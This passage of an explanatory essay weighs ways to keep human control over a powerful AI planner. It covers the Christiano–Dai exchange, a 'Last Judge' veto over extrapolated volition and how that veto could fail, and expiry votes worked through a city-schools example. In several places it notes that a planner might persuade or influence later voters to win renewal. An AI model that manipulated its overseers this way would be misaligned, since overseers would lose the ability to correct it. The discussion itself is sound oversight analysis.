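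This requires AI systems that reliably serve the city, can compete with its rivals' systems, and protect its members from the side effects of competition, including persuasion. If one planner both ran the city's economy and advised its assembly, the city would not have decoupled the two.

Dai doubts that deliberation would go well without competition. Good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that had them conquered others, or grew so much richer that others copied them. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like clothing fashions. Christiano agrees that competition serves as a check and that removing it is frightening, but sees little evidence that societies decline permanently without it.

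The two also differ over how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation could destroy, and neither had data that could settle the matter. Dai guessed more than half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones.

Christiano suggests keeping some safe forms of competition, such as competition between states to be good places to live. Cities could compete for families in the same way. If parents kept moving away from cities with home tutoring, an assembly that had convinced itself to adopt it would have a reason to reconsider. Cities would find it easiest to agree on rules for this competition before they knew which of them would be richest, because a city that was clearly ahead would have less reason to accept limits on itself.

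### The Last Judge

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought better and had more time to grow wiser together. As a safeguard, a "Last Judge" could look at the finished result and approve or veto it, but not amend it.

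A Last Judge makes a single decision, so errors cannot build up over thirty handovers. But the judge has to assess the distant outcome all at once, which the chain was meant to avoid. One response is to use an *extrapolated* person as the judge, meaning an AI system's model of what somebody would think after learning and reflecting a great deal.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues against relying on the judge's veto. The veto could fail for technical reasons, or reckless people could remove it. If the judge kept saying no while a rival was about to launch something terrible, even sensible people might conclude that the judge was faulty, disable the veto and go ahead.

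The essay's more interesting argument is that a veto could work perfectly and still approve a disaster. Suppose the designers extrapolate a person called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so the process starts from something that isn't quite Steve. The resulting judge is clever enough to realise that it did not begin as a human, so it feels it has no right to block a human project and approves whatever the designers propose. The real Steve would not have objected either, because he never noticed the mistake.

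The designers could make this worse by adding an obvious safeguard, requiring judges to endorse the process that created them. They will then tend to get judges who cannot see what is wrong with that process. If the AI's goals rest on the same mistake, these judges will miss it there too.

Suppose 20% of the outcomes that reach a judge are bad, and the judge catches 90% of those. Then 2% of all outcomes are both bad and approved. But if half of the bad outcomes come from a mistake that the judge shares, and the judge catches none of these, the figure rises to 11% (10% from the shared mistake and 1% from the rest). A team with no judge might have worked harder and cut the share of bad outcomes to 5%, so the judge would have made things worse by making the team feel safe. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares this to a driver who believes that a seatbelt prevents every injury.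 It does not oppose using a seatbelt or a judge if people understand its limits.

An assembly that votes once on the whole school plan is close to being a Last Judge. If its members learned from the planner what children need, they may share the planner's mistakes.

### When a later vote is a real choice

Ordinary governments have a more modest way to leave questions to later people: they can pass a law that expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This is especially useful to a body that can only accept or reject proposals. If the assembly came to regret home tutoring, it couldn't propose going back, but it could end a plan that had an expiry date by voting against renewal. It could secure an expiry date by announcing that it would reject any plan without one.

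Several votes protect the city better than one. Suppose that the plan, if bad, costs the city 40 when it never goes back. After three years there is a 50% chance that the problem has come to light, and going back then limits the loss to 5. After ten years the chance is 90%, but going back leaves a loss of 30. The expected loss from a bad plan is:

- with a vote only in year 3, 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5;
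- with a vote only in year 10, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31;
- with both votes, 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 18.5.

If a good plan is still worth 20, the assembly could approve a plan with both votes in place when its chance of success was above 18.5/(20 + 18.5), or about 48%, compared with two-thirds if the decision could not be reversed.

These figures assume that "no" remains a practical answer. Britain's Parliament must renew the law governing its armed forces every five years, but nobody expects it to refuse, because the country would lose its legal means of disciplining soldiers. Home tutoring could become equally hard to end. If the city had sold its schools, a "no" would leave children with no teaching. If the members thought this as bad as a point at −3, they would accept anything up to 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, which is beyond the end of the scale. The expiry date would then help the planner,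 much as low fallback budgets helped superintendents in Oregon.

Stockholm arranged its vote better, because the congestion charge was already off by the referendum and residents could reject it by leaving it off. A school system is harder to restart, so to keep that choice open the city would have to pay to keep teachers and buildings ready. If this cost 8% of the old schools budget, the plan would save 22% instead of 30%. Members should compare the 22% saving with the status quo, because they can save 30% only by giving up the later choice.

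The voters also have to be able to want the alternative. By year 20, many of them would have grown up with tutors and might renew the plan because they had never known anything else. If some districts kept their classrooms, the city would have a working fallback and some voters who knew what learning in a classroom was like. Children from other districts could spend a term in those classrooms before they were old enough to vote.

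Renewals give the planner a reason to influence later voters, unless its training rewards only approval of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. Closing every school in one summer would break that rule even if the assembly had scheduled a vote for the following year.

Later votes do less for the first children to have tutors, since a child who starts at five will be fifteen when the assembly votes in year 10.
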